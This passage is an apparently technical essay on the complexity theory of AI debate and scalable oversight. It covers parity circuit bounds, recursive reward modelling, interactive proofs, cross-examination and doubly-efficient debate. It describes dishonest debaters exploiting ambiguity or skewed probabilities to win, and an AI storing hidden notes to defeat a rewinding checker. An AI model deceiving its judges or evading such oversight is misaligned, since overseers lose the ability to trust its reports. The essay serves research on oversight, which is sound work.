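The players can save moves by taking turns dividing the range. With 30 clauses, Alice divides it into 1,024 blocks and says whether each contains an odd or even number of approved versions. Bob picks a block, claims the opposite about it, and makes his own claims about 1,024 smaller parts of that block. Alice picks a part that Bob has described wrongly and gives the judge's verdict on each of the 1,024 versions in it. Bob then picks one version for the judge to read. This takes four moves instead of six, and because the side changes at every move, it is an opposed ladder with an answer and three critiques. But three of the four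 messages still contain 1,024 claims each, and with 300 clauses each of those messages would again need 2¹⁰⁰ claims.

### Why no cleverer short ladder exists

Complexity theorists have proved that no other method avoids this growth. Their proofs are about circuits of OR gates, which output 1 if at least one input is 1, and AND gates, which output 1 only if every input is 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, and a circuit's depth is its number of layers.

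An opposed ladder translates into such a circuit. The circuit's inputs are the judge's verdicts on all N = 2ⁿ versions. Each "there is a message" becomes a layer of OR gates, each with one input per possible message, and each "for every message" becomes a layer of AND gates. If the judge reads one version at the end, a ladder of d messages becomes a circuit of depth d. If the messages together contain M bits, the circuit has roughly 2^M gates. A judge who reads several versions adds at most one more layer.

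The circuit has to compute parity, that is, decide whether the number of 1s among its inputs is odd or even. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1981 that no circuit of fixed depth can do this with a polynomial number of gates. According to the history in Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015), *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*, they also showed that a sufficiently strong bound would yield an oracle for which PSPACE and the polynomial hierarchy differ. Their own bound was too weak to rule out a short ladder, because messages of polynomial length in n produce circuits with more gates than any polynomial in N. Yao proved a strong enough bound in 1985, and soon afterwards Håstad found the best possible one. For a circuit of depth d, the number of gates must be at least exponential in N^(1/(d−1)).

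For the four-move ladder, N^(1/(d−1)) is 2^(n/3), which is also the number of claims in each of its long messages, so dividing the range in turn is close to the best possible method. *Separating Circuits* (2021) gives an explicit version of the bound, requiring at least 2^(N^(1/(d−1))/10) gates. With 300 clauses, the messages of any four-move ladder must therefore total more than 10²⁹ bits if the judge reads one version at the end.

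Håstad's proof works by showing that a small circuit becomes simpler when most of its inputs are fixed at random, while parity does not.

1. Fix most of the inputs to 0 or 1 at random and leave the rest free. Parity on all the inputs becomes either parity or its opposite on the free ones.
2. Look at a small piece of the circuit's bottom two layers, such as an OR of several ANDs. The random values will probably settle most of it. What remains usually depends on so few look-ups that it can be rewritten as an AND of several ORs.
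3. If the layer above also consists of AND gates, the two AND layers merge, and the circuit loses one layer.
4. Repeat until only two layers are left, with each bottom gate reading fewer inputs than are still free.
5. No such circuit computes parity. In an OR of ANDs, some AND gate that can output 1 ignores a free input. Changing that input changes the parity but leaves the gate at 1, so the circuit gives the wrong answer for one of the two settings.

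Steps 2 and 3 correspond to swapping two moves in a debate. The swap puts two messages from the same side next to each other, and they merge into one under the rule about changes of side.

The rewriting in step 2 is known as the switching lemma. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) uses a version in which each bottom AND reads at most w inputs and a fraction σ < 1/5 of all inputs stays free. The chance that what remains needs more than t look-ups is at most (10σw)^t. If w is 20 and one input in 2,000 stays free, the chance of needing more than 20 look-ups is at most 1 in 10²⁰.

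Wesonga directed AI coding agents in writing a version of the whole proof that Lean can check, and obtained the same exponent as Håstad.

### What the gap means for a human judge

The parity result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that PSPACE is larger than NP. If the players and H can learn the judge's verdicts only by asking for them one at a time, then for any fixed number of moves and any polynomial limit on message length, some pattern of verdicts makes the ladder give the wrong answer. A standard construction combines these patterns into one black-box judge on which every fixed-length ladder fails, while n rounds of debate still succeed.

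Such judges are common. Rossman and colleagues report that Cai, and independently Babai, extended the separation to a judge who decides each version by tossing a coin. Cai proved this by showing that circuits of fixed depth and less than exponential size agree with parity on barely more than half of all inputs. A ladder that is too short therefore does little better than guessing across all patterns of verdicts.

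Rossman and colleagues obtain a similar result for ladders that are only one move too short. Their test question is a game in which two players take turns choosing a branch of a tree for d moves, and the judge approves or rejects the position they reach. A circuit of depth d can compute the winner. A circuit of depth d − 1 computes the winner correctly for barely more than half of all possible patterns of verdicts, unless it is exponentially larger. With a random oracle, each additional change of side therefore enlarges the class.

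These results are weaker evidence about a judge whose verdicts follow a pattern. *Oracle Separations for RPH* (Hamm, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) describes oracle separations as an indication that two classes differ, but it also recounts Bennett and Gill's 1981 proposal that classes which differ relative to a random oracle must also differ without one. Other researchers refuted this in 1994, using two classes that are equal without an oracle but differ relative to a random one.

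Human judgement follows patterns, and even a simple one can make the parity question easy. Suppose the client rejects a version exactly when it contains an optional clause he or she dislikes. If g of the optional clauses are unobjectionable, each can be in or out, so the client approves 2^g versions. This number is even whenever g is at least 1, so a short message naming one unobjectionable clause proves that the answer is yes and replaces the 300-round debate. The lower bound therefore applies to questions whose cases have to be judged separately, and the number of rounds a practical ladder needs depends on how much the judge's verdicts on different cases have in common.

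### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way of training AI systems that also builds up assistance level by level. In ordinary reward modelling, a user rates an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent learns to earn high predicted ratings. In the recursive version, the first agent, A1, then helps the user rate the work of a second agent, A2, which helps with a third, and so on.

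One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take far too long, so assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel.

Leike and colleagues compare this process to the polynomial hierarchy. A2 proposes x, A1 responds with y, and the user evaluates the result. In their notation, this is ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where φ is the user's yes-or-no evaluation. They write that the method can handle problems with k alternating choices at recursion depth k.

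By the rule about changes of side, this holds only if each agent gains when the agent it evaluates fails. An assistant that summarises a plot is not trying to make the user reject the novel, so no part of its job corresponds to "for all y". One reader raised this objection in an online discussion of the paper, and the reply gave an example in which the alternation does occur. One agent proposes a plan, the other names the plan's greatest weakness, and the user judges the plan with that weakness in mind. This is an opposed ladder with two messages, and it reaches Sigma-2.

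The paper describes a similar case, in which the user has to divide the evaluation into parts. If the user forgets a part, the agent may do something undesirable there without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the division and another could point out any missing parts.

If the assistants only answer questions, and each answer comes with a proof the user can check, the result about low oracles applies. An agent that proposes x and a user who evaluates x with the assistants' help can together still solve only problems in NP, though this help may save the user a great deal of time.

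Leike and colleagues are optimistic about how much ground a fixed depth can cover. They note that mathematicians can write almost any formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. The parity question has this form as well, since an even number of approvals can be expressed in two steps:

- there is a table that records, after each version, whether the number of approvals so far is odd or even, ending with "even";
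- for every line of the table, that line follows correctly from the one before it.

The side changes only once, but the table has 2ⁿ lines, so the messages may have to be exponentially long. A finite number of quantifiers therefore does not guarantee a short ladder.

If the designer trains the agents one after another, their number is fixed before the user asks a question, so at best the method reaches a fixed level of the hierarchy. But Leike and colleagues add that all the agents could be copies of the same system, in which case the depth need not be fixed.

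Hubinger classifies a version in which a single model can consult itself. His earlier post placed recursive reward modelling in PSPACE alongside debate. The follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, leaves debate at PSPACE but moves recursive reward modelling up to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, with no separate limit on memory. EXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger. (HCH is an idealised person who can consult copies of himself or herself, who can do the same in turn. In the weak version they exchange only text of limited length.)

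In his construction, a model M learns to answer questions about the execution of a long program. The user rewards M for giving the answer the user would reach with M's help.

1. To say what state the program is in after step i, the user asks M for the state after step i − 1 and for the contents of the memory cells near the program's current position. One step of the program then gives the answer.
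2. To say what a particular memory cell contains after step i, the user asks M about the relevant cell after step i − 1.
3. The user already knows the state of the program and its memory at step 0.

At step 1, the user can work out every answer from what is known about step 0, so a perfectly trained M must give the correct answers. The user's answers at step 2 are then correct too, and so on to the end of the run. The program may take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but every question is short because the number 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. The memory can be exponentially large because nobody has to write all of it down. In the halving debate, by contrast, Alice has to fit a full snapshot of the memory into each message.

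Hubinger's classification and the one by Leike and colleagues therefore describe different games. Leike and colleagues count alternating sides in a chain of fixed length, whereas Hubinger's construction has no opposing sides and gets its power from the user's trust in a model, M, whose answers depend on one another through an exponentially long chain. This trust is justified only if M is perfect. If M made one independent error in every trillion answers, a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would contain about 10¹⁸ errors, and any of them could spread to every later answer. Leike and colleagues consider it an open question whether mistakes by one agent lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether training can be designed to dampen them.

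## What changes when the judge can question the adviser

With a written argument, the judge can decide only problems in NP, and letting the judge ask questions doesn't change this if Alice can predict them. Suppose the judge follows fixed instructions, so each question depends only on what Alice has already said. Alice knows the instructions and has unlimited computing power, so she can work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation. The judge then only has to read it and check that the questions are the ones the instructions produce. The conversation is a short written proof, so the class is still NP.

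Alice can't write the conversation beforehand if the judge chooses questions by tossing coins. Theorists call such a conversation an interactive proof, and IP is the class of problems it can settle with a small chance of error. In 1992, Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. A single adviser who has to answer random questions can therefore settle every problem that a debate can.

### Catching a false count with random numbers

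The parity question asked whether a client would approve an even number of versions of a contract. Suppose the contract has three optional clauses, x, y and z, and the client is known to approve exactly those versions that include x or y (or both) and also include z. Three of the eight versions pass. Alice falsely claims that four do, which would make the number even.

The judge can expose her with the sum-check, a method that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised in 1989. It starts by turning the rule into arithmetic. Write 1 if a clause is in the contract and 0 if it is out. "And" becomes multiplication, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. ("Not x" would become 1 − x.) The rule is then

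P(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z,

which equals 1 for an approved version and 0 for a rejected one. The number of approved versions is the sum of P over all eight.

P can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, P(7, 3, 5) is −55. Inputs like these don't correspond to any contract, but the method relies on the values P takes there.

1. Alice gives a formula for the number of approved versions in terms of x. It has to be a straight line, because P contains no higher power of x. The judge checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to her claimed total of 4. The true line is x + 1, whose values add up to 3, so Alice's line must be a different one.
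2. The judge sets x to a random whole number from 0 to 100. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance of hitting the crossing point is at most 1 in 101. Otherwise, Alice is now committed to a false total for that value of x.
3. They do the same for y, and then for z.
4. The judge puts the three random numbers into P and compares the result with Alice's last value.

| Round | Alice's total (true total) | Alice's line | True line | Random number | Alice's new value | True value |
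|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (3) | 2x + 1 | x + 1 | x = 7 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 (8) | y + 7 | 7 − 6y | y = 3 | 10 | −11 |
| 3 | 10 (−11) | 10z | −11z | z = 5 | 50 | −55 |

Alice ends up claiming that P(7, 3, 5) is 50, but the judge's own calculation gives −55. Her chance of escaping detection over the three rounds is at most 3 in 101, and a wider range of random numbers makes it smaller. If she had known the first number would be 7, she could have chosen a false line that crosses the true one at x = 7 and told the truth from then on.

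In the halving debate, Bob had to know which half contained the error. Here a random number does his job, because a line that is wrong at 0 or 1 is wrong almost everywhere else too. A contract with 300 optional clauses needs 300 rounds, although it has 2³⁰⁰ versions. (To stop the numbers growing too large, the parties keep only remainders after division by a large prime. If a clause appears several times in the rule, the lines become curves, which can cross more often, so the prime has to be larger.)

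Alice can use the same method to prove that a formula has no satisfying setting, by proving that the count is zero. This is a coNP problem, which a written argument probably can't settle. Shamir extended the method to formulas with any number of alternating choices, so it covers every problem in PSPACE.

The number of rounds has to grow with the size of the problem, as it does in debate. Babai and Moran showed that any fixed number of rounds of random questions can decide no more problems than a single question and reply. The resulting class, AM, contains only problems that can be written with two alternating choices, "for all" and then "there is". An opposed ladder with ten critiques reaches Sigma-11, which allows eleven alternating choices. With a small fixed number of messages, then, an opponent helps the judge more than the ability to ask questions does.

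### Why the method fails on human judgement

In the last step of the sum-check, the judge has to work out P(7, 3, 5), which is easy when the rule is written down. But if approval is the client's reaction to reading a version, there are only eight versions to react to, and the client has no opinion about a contract in which x is 7, y is 3 and z is 5. Alice could offer a formula that she says matches the client's reactions, but the judge would have to read the versions to check.

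Cleverer questioning would not help. Suppose there are 300 optional clauses, the client's verdicts are a black box, and the number of approved versions is even.

1. By completeness, Alice has a way of answering that will probably convince the judge that the number is even.
2. Now reverse the client's verdict on one version, v. The number becomes odd, so by soundness Alice should probably fail.
3. Alice answers exactly as she would have before the change. The judge notices nothing unless he or she happens to read v.
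4. A judge who reads a million of the 2³⁰⁰ versions has, on average, less than one chance in 10⁸⁴ of reading any particular one. For at least one choice of v, Alice is therefore almost as convincing as before, and the judge accepts a false claim.

In a debate, Bob knows which verdict changed and can lead the judge to v by halving.

In 1988, Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that the same is true for almost all oracles. IP and PSPACE therefore differ with probability 1 relative to a random oracle, which makes them a counterexample to Bennett and Gill's proposal about random oracles.

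The theorem about debate holds relative to every oracle because its proof doesn't depend on how H works internally. The players take turns making choices, and H then gives a verdict, with or without consulting an oracle. In the halving debate, the last disputed step may be a question for the client, in which case the judge asks the client only that question.

A result "relativises" if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle. Irving argues that an interactive-proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because we can't write a human judge down as a circuit or ask the judge for verdicts at points like (7, 3, 5). *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) attributes the same requirement to the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute.

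This is a rule of thumb for tasks that depend on human judgement. If the task is to check that a program followed its code, the rule is explicit and a single adviser keeps its full power. A contract may involve both kinds of task. Adding up the payments is arithmetic, but deciding whether the notice period is reasonable takes human judgement.

Passing the test also doesn't make a scheme safe. Nayebi (2025) objects in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that debate needs the human oracle to be correct and unbiased. If the client misjudges the last disputed clause, the debate gives the wrong verdict however well the players perform. Adding an opponent also requires assuming that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic. They show that questioning a single adviser can be enough if a small share of wrong judgements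 would not change the conclusion. The parity question does not meet this condition, because a single wrong judgement changes the answer.

### Advisers who cannot hear each other

In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs in which a judge questions two advisers who share a goal but can't communicate, much as police question suspects separately so that they can't adjust their stories to match. Babai, Fortnow and Lund then proved that questioning such advisers lets the judge verify "yes" answers to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems where those answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger.

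The second adviser keeps the first one consistent. Suppose Alice claims to have a table of 2¹⁰⁰ entries, too long to show anyone. The judge asks one adviser for several entries and the other for one of those entries, chosen at random. The second adviser doesn't know what else the judge has asked, so its answer can depend only on which entry the judge requests. If the first adviser has changed even one of m entries to suit the questions, the judge notices with probability at least 1 in m. The judge can repeat the test to raise this probability.

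A consistent table can still be wrong, and a judge who samples a few entries will almost certainly miss an isolated error. The proof therefore uses algebra again to spread an error in one place through the table. Because it relies on algebra, it fails in the same way as the sum-check. Chang and colleagues extend their random-oracle result to proofs with several advisers. The argument about reversing a verdict also applies unchanged, since advisers with a shared goal can all behave as if nobody had reversed it.

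An opponent can replace the algebra. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ events must each be scheduled in the morning, afternoon or evening. A short program specifies which pairs of events may not share a slot, and Alice claims that a timetable without clashes exists.

1. Bob names two events that he says clash in Alice's timetable.
2. The judge asks one copy of Alice when the first event takes place, and another copy when the second does. Neither copy knows which pair Bob named.
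3. Alice wins if the two slots are different.

If Alice answered both questions herself, she could give two different slots for whichever pair of events Bob named. The copies can't do this, so their answers form one fixed timetable. If every timetable has a clash, so does theirs, and Bob finds it. If the copies answer at random, the judge has to repeat the questions. The argument still works if a human decides whether two events may share a slot, because the judge asks about only one pair.

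Barnes, Christiano and colleagues call this cross-examination in *Writeup*, a report on research at OpenAI in late 2019. They came to it through debates between people. In one, about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg's displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase, or that of the ice and air together, which does not. Only an increase in the total would make the water spill. Whenever the opponent attacked one step, the dishonest debater used the meaning that made that step true.

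Under their rules, the opponent can question a copy of the debater as it was when it made the claim, asking the same question about ten times and choosing one answer to show the judge. The copy has to explain what "the iceberg" means without knowing which step the opponent is attacking. The questioning also saves the judge's time because it happens outside the main debate.

Barnes and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the halving debate. If a program's snapshots are too long to write down, Alice can only describe the halfway snapshot vaguely. Exponentially many versions of it may fit each half of the run even though none fits both, so Bob can't tell which half to dispute. Cross-examination solves this because Alice's early copies give a definite answer about every bit of every snapshot. Bob can find a step where those answers are inconsistent, and if Alice later changes a bit, he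 can quote the copy that contradicts her.

They conclude that cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. The full proof is in a separate document. One reader found it hard to parse and asked for a version in standard terms. Brown-Cohen et al. and Nayebi both repeat the result.

### The assumptions behind the extra power

It is easy to copy a trained model and hide later messages from the copies, but harder to ensure that Bob knows how the copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does, because the debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. A commenter objected that two identical players given different puzzles would each work on their own puzzle and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computation as well as their trained weights, in effect becoming one model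 with two outputs. Nobody in the exchange claimed to know whether this would work.

Bob also has to search an exponentially large table for a single flaw. He can do this in the proof because he has unlimited computing power, but Barnes and colleagues worry that a real debater could force a draw with an argument too long for either side to understand.

They also suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. Their example is rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates can match by choosing predictably, but then their opponents can predict the move too, and if they choose unpredictably, they may not match. If the players in a cross-examined debate face the same problem, we can't use a theorem about optimal play to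 predict how trained models will behave, because training may never converge.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* goes beyond NEXP by using pointers, which are short references to text of any length that can itself contain more pointers. It uses them to place two of Hubinger's schemes at R, the class of all problems that some program always answers eventually, however much time and memory it needs. One is the strong version of HCH, in which the idealised people who consult one another can exchange pointers. The other is market making, in which one model predicts what the judge will eventually believe and a second earns a reward for arguments that change the prediction.

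The construction stores the program's memory as a chain of pointers. At each step the judge follows a few of them, works out the next state and asks the model what the program will answer from that state. As in Hubinger's construction for EXP, the answers depend on one another in a long chain, so the model has to be perfect. The pointers also require unlimited storage, which no computer has. Hubinger, who says he is not a complexity theorist, presents the results as lower bounds on what the schemes can do.

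### Questioning the critics on a ladder

Questions from the judge can strengthen some reward schemes that were weak in the written ladder. Critics with a shared goal behave like a single adviser, so when the rule is explicit, random questions expand the class of problems the judge can decide with their help from NP to PSPACE.

A neutral critic gains even more. When it could only submit a written critique, it could handle only problems in both NP and coNP. By answering the judge's random questions, it can prove either a "yes" or a "no" on any PSPACE problem, because reversing the answers to a PSPACE problem gives another PSPACE problem.

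| Ladder with a growing number of messages | Judge only reads | Judge asks random questions about an explicit rule | Judge asks random questions about black-box verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-goal | NP | PSPACE | cannot settle the parity question |
| Neutral, with a proof for every trusted verdict | both NP and coNP | PSPACE | cannot settle the parity question |
| Opposed | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

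The opposed ladder stays at PSPACE as long as every player sees all the questions and answers, but questions may let it finish sooner. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that Feige and Kilian (1997) found protocols with two competing players that decide PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than ordinary interactive proofs. These protocols also use algebra and don't relativise, so they don't avoid the parity bound for a black-box judge.

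Separating the critics can take a ladder beyond PSPACE. *Constraint Logic*, a paper on the complexity of games, shows the same pattern for games with a polynomial number of moves: it places one-player games in NP, two-player games in PSPACE, and team games in NEXP when teammates have different information. If the number of moves is unlimited, the team games become undecidable, which means that no program can always work out who wins (Demaine and Heroor, 2014, *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*).

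Hiding messages helps only if somebody compares the answers. If C3 can't see C2, it can't reply to C2, and the ladder gets worse. It is more useful to keep a copy of the answerer from before C1 wrote its critique. Suppose the answerer defends clause 14 on two grounds: the supplier always gives reasonable notice of a price rise, and reasonable notice leaves the client time to cancel. C1 can ask the copy whether an email on Sunday about a rise on Monday counts as reasonable notice. If the copy says yes, C1 attacks the claim that the client has time to cancel. If it says no, C1 looks for evidence that the supplier sends such emails.

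## Debates in which the honest side needs only modest computation

In a halving debate about a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, an honest Alice has to know what the program's memory contains halfway through. In general, she can only find out by running the program that far, which would take trillions of years. A dishonest Alice can make up an answer in a moment. The PSPACE theorem therefore does not rule out that lying wins every debate between players that people can build.

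Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting how much computation the honest debater may need. They call their model doubly-efficient debate, after an older type of interactive proof in which the adviser and the judge are both efficient.

### A time limit for the honest player only

A protocol in this model gives instructions to an honest Alice, an honest Bob and a judge, and it has to meet the usual completeness and soundness conditions. The debate is doubly efficient if:

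- the honest players' running time is polynomial in n, the length of the question;
- the judge's running time grows at most in proportion to n and to l, the length of one query to the oracle that stands for human judgement;
- the number of queries the judge makes grows more slowly than n, and ideally does not grow at all.

An honest player with modest computation must be able to beat a dishonest player who has no time limit. With this requirement, the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie becomes a property that one can prove about a particular protocol.

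The definition also matters for training. Suppose Alice's reward is the probability that the judge says yes, and Bob's is the probability that the judge says no. In any protocol that meets the definition, the player defending the correct answer has a strategy that needs only modest computation and earns more than half the reward, whatever the opponent does. Self-play may still fail to find that strategy, but a real model could carry it out.

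Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to judge debates only during training. Once the models are in use, they still debate, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### Halving a computation that the players can run

The simplest protocol is the halving debate again, now for a program that finishes in a polynomial number of steps, T, and uses S units of memory. Alice runs the program once and keeps a record, so she can supply any snapshot. Bob reruns the disputed stretch from the snapshots she has given and picks the half in which she goes wrong. The disputed stretch halves each round, so for a program of a million steps he runs at most about two million steps over 20 rounds.

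Both honest players need time proportional to T log T, where the log T factor comes from tracking the position in memory. The judge reads about log T snapshots of size S, which takes time proportional to S log T, and makes a constant number of queries. By comparison, the best single-adviser method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes the judge time proportional to S², times logarithmic factors, and doesn't work with an oracle.

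Halving works well when S is small. But a program that reviews a contract may keep notes on every clause, and the judge would then have to handle 20 complete sets of notes.

### One named line in a written record

Cross-examination removes the work of reading snapshots. Consider a procedure for reviewing a contract with 400 clauses. A lawyer judges whether each clause could harm the client, and then whether each pair of clauses could do so in combination. There are 79,800 pairs, so the full review takes 80,200 judgements. The contract passes if the lawyer finds no harm.

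1. Alice writes out the whole review, including the answer she expects the lawyer to give to each question.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines on which it depends.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the one Bob named. If it records a lawyer's answer, the judge puts that question to a lawyer.
4. Alice wins if the line is correct.

If Alice's record is correct, it doesn't matter which line Bob names. If her conclusion is false, her record must contain a wrong line. The first wrong line either doesn't follow from the correct lines before it or misreports what the lawyer would say. Bob can find it by carrying out the review himself.

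Each honest player carries out one review, which takes time proportional to T log T. The judge's time is proportional to l log T, which covers the text of one question and the line numbers. The lawyer answers one question instead of 80,200.

Alice must not be able to change a line after hearing Bob's objection, so the judge relies on either a written record or a copy of Alice that has not seen the objection. The NEXP result for cross-examination uses a similar exchange about an exponentially long record, but here an honest Alice can write out the full record.

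### Raters who disagree

Lawyers often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow the oracle to answer at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice can then cheat without stating anything false. If half of all lawyers would object to a clause, she can record an approval, and Bob cannot show that she is wrong. She can do this on every doubtful line and reach a conclusion that an honest review would almost never reach.

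Their protocol for this case makes Alice commit to probabilities and takes the choice of outcome away from her. For each line of the record:

1. Alice states p, the probability that the entry is 1. For a question to the lawyers, p is the share who would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
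3. The entry is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from p.

If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict. The sum in step 2 is random if at least one of the two numbers is random, so a dishonest player can't steer the entries.

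Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest statistically. Suppose Alice discards a study and states that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them find a clear flaw.

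Small errors in p can add up over a long record. If each of the 80,200 checks in the contract review has a 99.999 per cent chance of passing, the contract passes about 45 per cent of the time. If Alice rounds each figure up to 100 per cent, the contract always passes, but Bob would need an enormous number of raters to prove any single figure wrong.

The theorem therefore covers only procedures whose result is not too sensitive to such errors. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′ and every input x,

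|P[M with O says yes to x] − P[M with O′ says yes to x]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any one question).

The contract review has a K of about 80,000 when nearly every lawyer would pass every check. K falls to about 5 if the procedure instead puts each question to 101 lawyers and takes the majority view, and nine lawyers in ten would agree on every question. Each probability then has to move by about 0.2 before the result is likely to change.

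If M gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, a correct claim wins the debate with probability at least 3/5 and a false claim with probability at most 2/5. The proof for correct claims starts from two-thirds and subtracts 1/150 for errors in the stated probabilities, then two percentage points each for Alice's sampling errors and the judge's, which leaves more than 3/5. The majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

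The number of human judgements is proportional to K² and does not depend on the length of the record. But the constant is so large that the protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements when K is 1, and about 500 million when K is 5. The full contract review, with 101 lawyers for each question, takes only 8.1 million. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows, and it guarantees fewer judgements than a full review only for computations far longer than this one. Even then, K has to grow more slowly than the square root of T.

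### Solutions that Alice proposes

In these protocols everyone knows the procedure, and Alice only has to carry it out. People more often ask an AI to come up with something, such as a plan or a draft contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend both cross-examination protocols to this case. Alice proposes a solution w, and the debaters argue about whether w passes a check that people could carry out in full if they had the time.

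In the caffeine example, the researcher might ask for a plan, a justification of each step, and the results of following the plan. The plan and its justification are w. The check is to verify that every step is sound and then execute the plan.

When human answers are fixed, the problems covered are those in NP relative to the oracle, meaning that a correct "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in a polynomial number of steps and human judgements. When the answers are random, the class is MA (Merlin–Arthur). If the correct answer is yes, some proof w passes the check more than two-thirds of the time, and if it is no, every w passes less than one-third of the time. The judge still makes a constant number of queries for fixed answers and about K² for random ones.

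The honest players' time limit applies only once Alice has w. It excludes the time needed to find a good plan to use as w, which may be far longer. If Alice hasn't found a valid w, she loses even if one exists, so her loss shows only that her own proposal fails.

### A cheaper check of the same class of problems

A patient judge with only a written argument can also settle every problem in NP relative to human judgement. Adding Bob therefore does not enlarge the class here, even though an answer followed by an opposed critique can reach Sigma-2 in general. Bob's message is too short to add that power. He only picks one of 80,200 lines, which takes 17 bits, so a patient judge could try every message he might send.

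No other protocol of this kind can do better, because a judge could work through the whole debate alone:

1. Take Alice's proposed w.
2. Follow the instructions for the honest Alice and the honest Bob, asking a person whenever either of them would consult the oracle. Both run in polynomial time, so this also takes polynomial time.
3. Accept w if the honest Alice wins.

If the claim is true and the witness w is valid, the honest Alice beats every opponent, including the honest Bob. If the claim is false, the honest Bob beats every opponent, including an Alice who follows the honest instructions with an invalid w. Simulating the debate between the two honest strategies therefore gives the right verdict, so the problem is in NP relative to the oracle, or in MA if the debate uses randomness. If no witness is needed, the honest players could solve the problem themselves.

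Debate saves the judge time. A long critique ladder is unnecessary once Alice has written out the full argument and the judge can check any single line. One critic rewarded for finding a mistake is then enough, without C2 or C3.

A single adviser cannot match this saving in general because the judge will probably miss the one judgement that decides the answer, as with the parity question. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-adviser protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. Random checks do work for the more robust conclusions that Chen and colleagues consider. If a false conclusion requires at least 5 per cent of the lines to be false, 60 random checks will find one of those lines about 95 per cent of the time.

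Such checks need more human judgements when some questions depend on earlier answers. If the questions form d layers, the protocol that Chen and colleagues prove secure against an adviser with unlimited computing power takes about d/ε judgements, where ε is the share of wrong answers that the conclusion can withstand. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 1/ε. The judge restores the AI to an earlier saved state before each question, so its answer cannot depend on the other questions. The method fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the judge does not reset. In a test with an image classifier in place of a human judge, the checker made a median of 76 queries for computations containing up to 67 million queries.

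| Method | Problems covered, relative to human judgement | Work for the honest side | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone with a written argument | NP | writing the argument | every one in the argument |
| Bob names one line | NP | one run of the check for each player | a constant number |
| Bob challenges one probability | MA, if the check is K-Lipschitz | about K² runs of the check, times a log factor | about K² |
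| Single adviser with rewinding | computations that withstand a share ε of wrong answers | about one run | about 1/ε |
| Optimal debate with a growing number of rounds | PSPACE | possibly exponential | a constant number |

An opponent lets the judge check fragile conclusions with little work, but only if one of the two players is honest. Guan and colleagues object that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the models can be trusted. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) propose another way to avoid relying on an honest opponent. Whoever answers an oracle query signs the answer digitally, and a single adviser then proves that it used the signed answers correctly. This suits a database that can sign its answers automatically, but a lawyer serving as the oracle would still have to make and sign all 80,200 judgements.

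### Counting the bits the judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* states its log n result in terms of debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function, this is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and transcript combined, to be sure of the right verdict. The players have unlimited computing power, and the transcript can be any length.

Suppose a circuit of a million AND and OR gates, each with two inputs, computes the function. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not match its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit message and three bits of Alice's record (that gate's output and its two inputs), for a total of 23 bits. In general, the judge needs to read only log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates.

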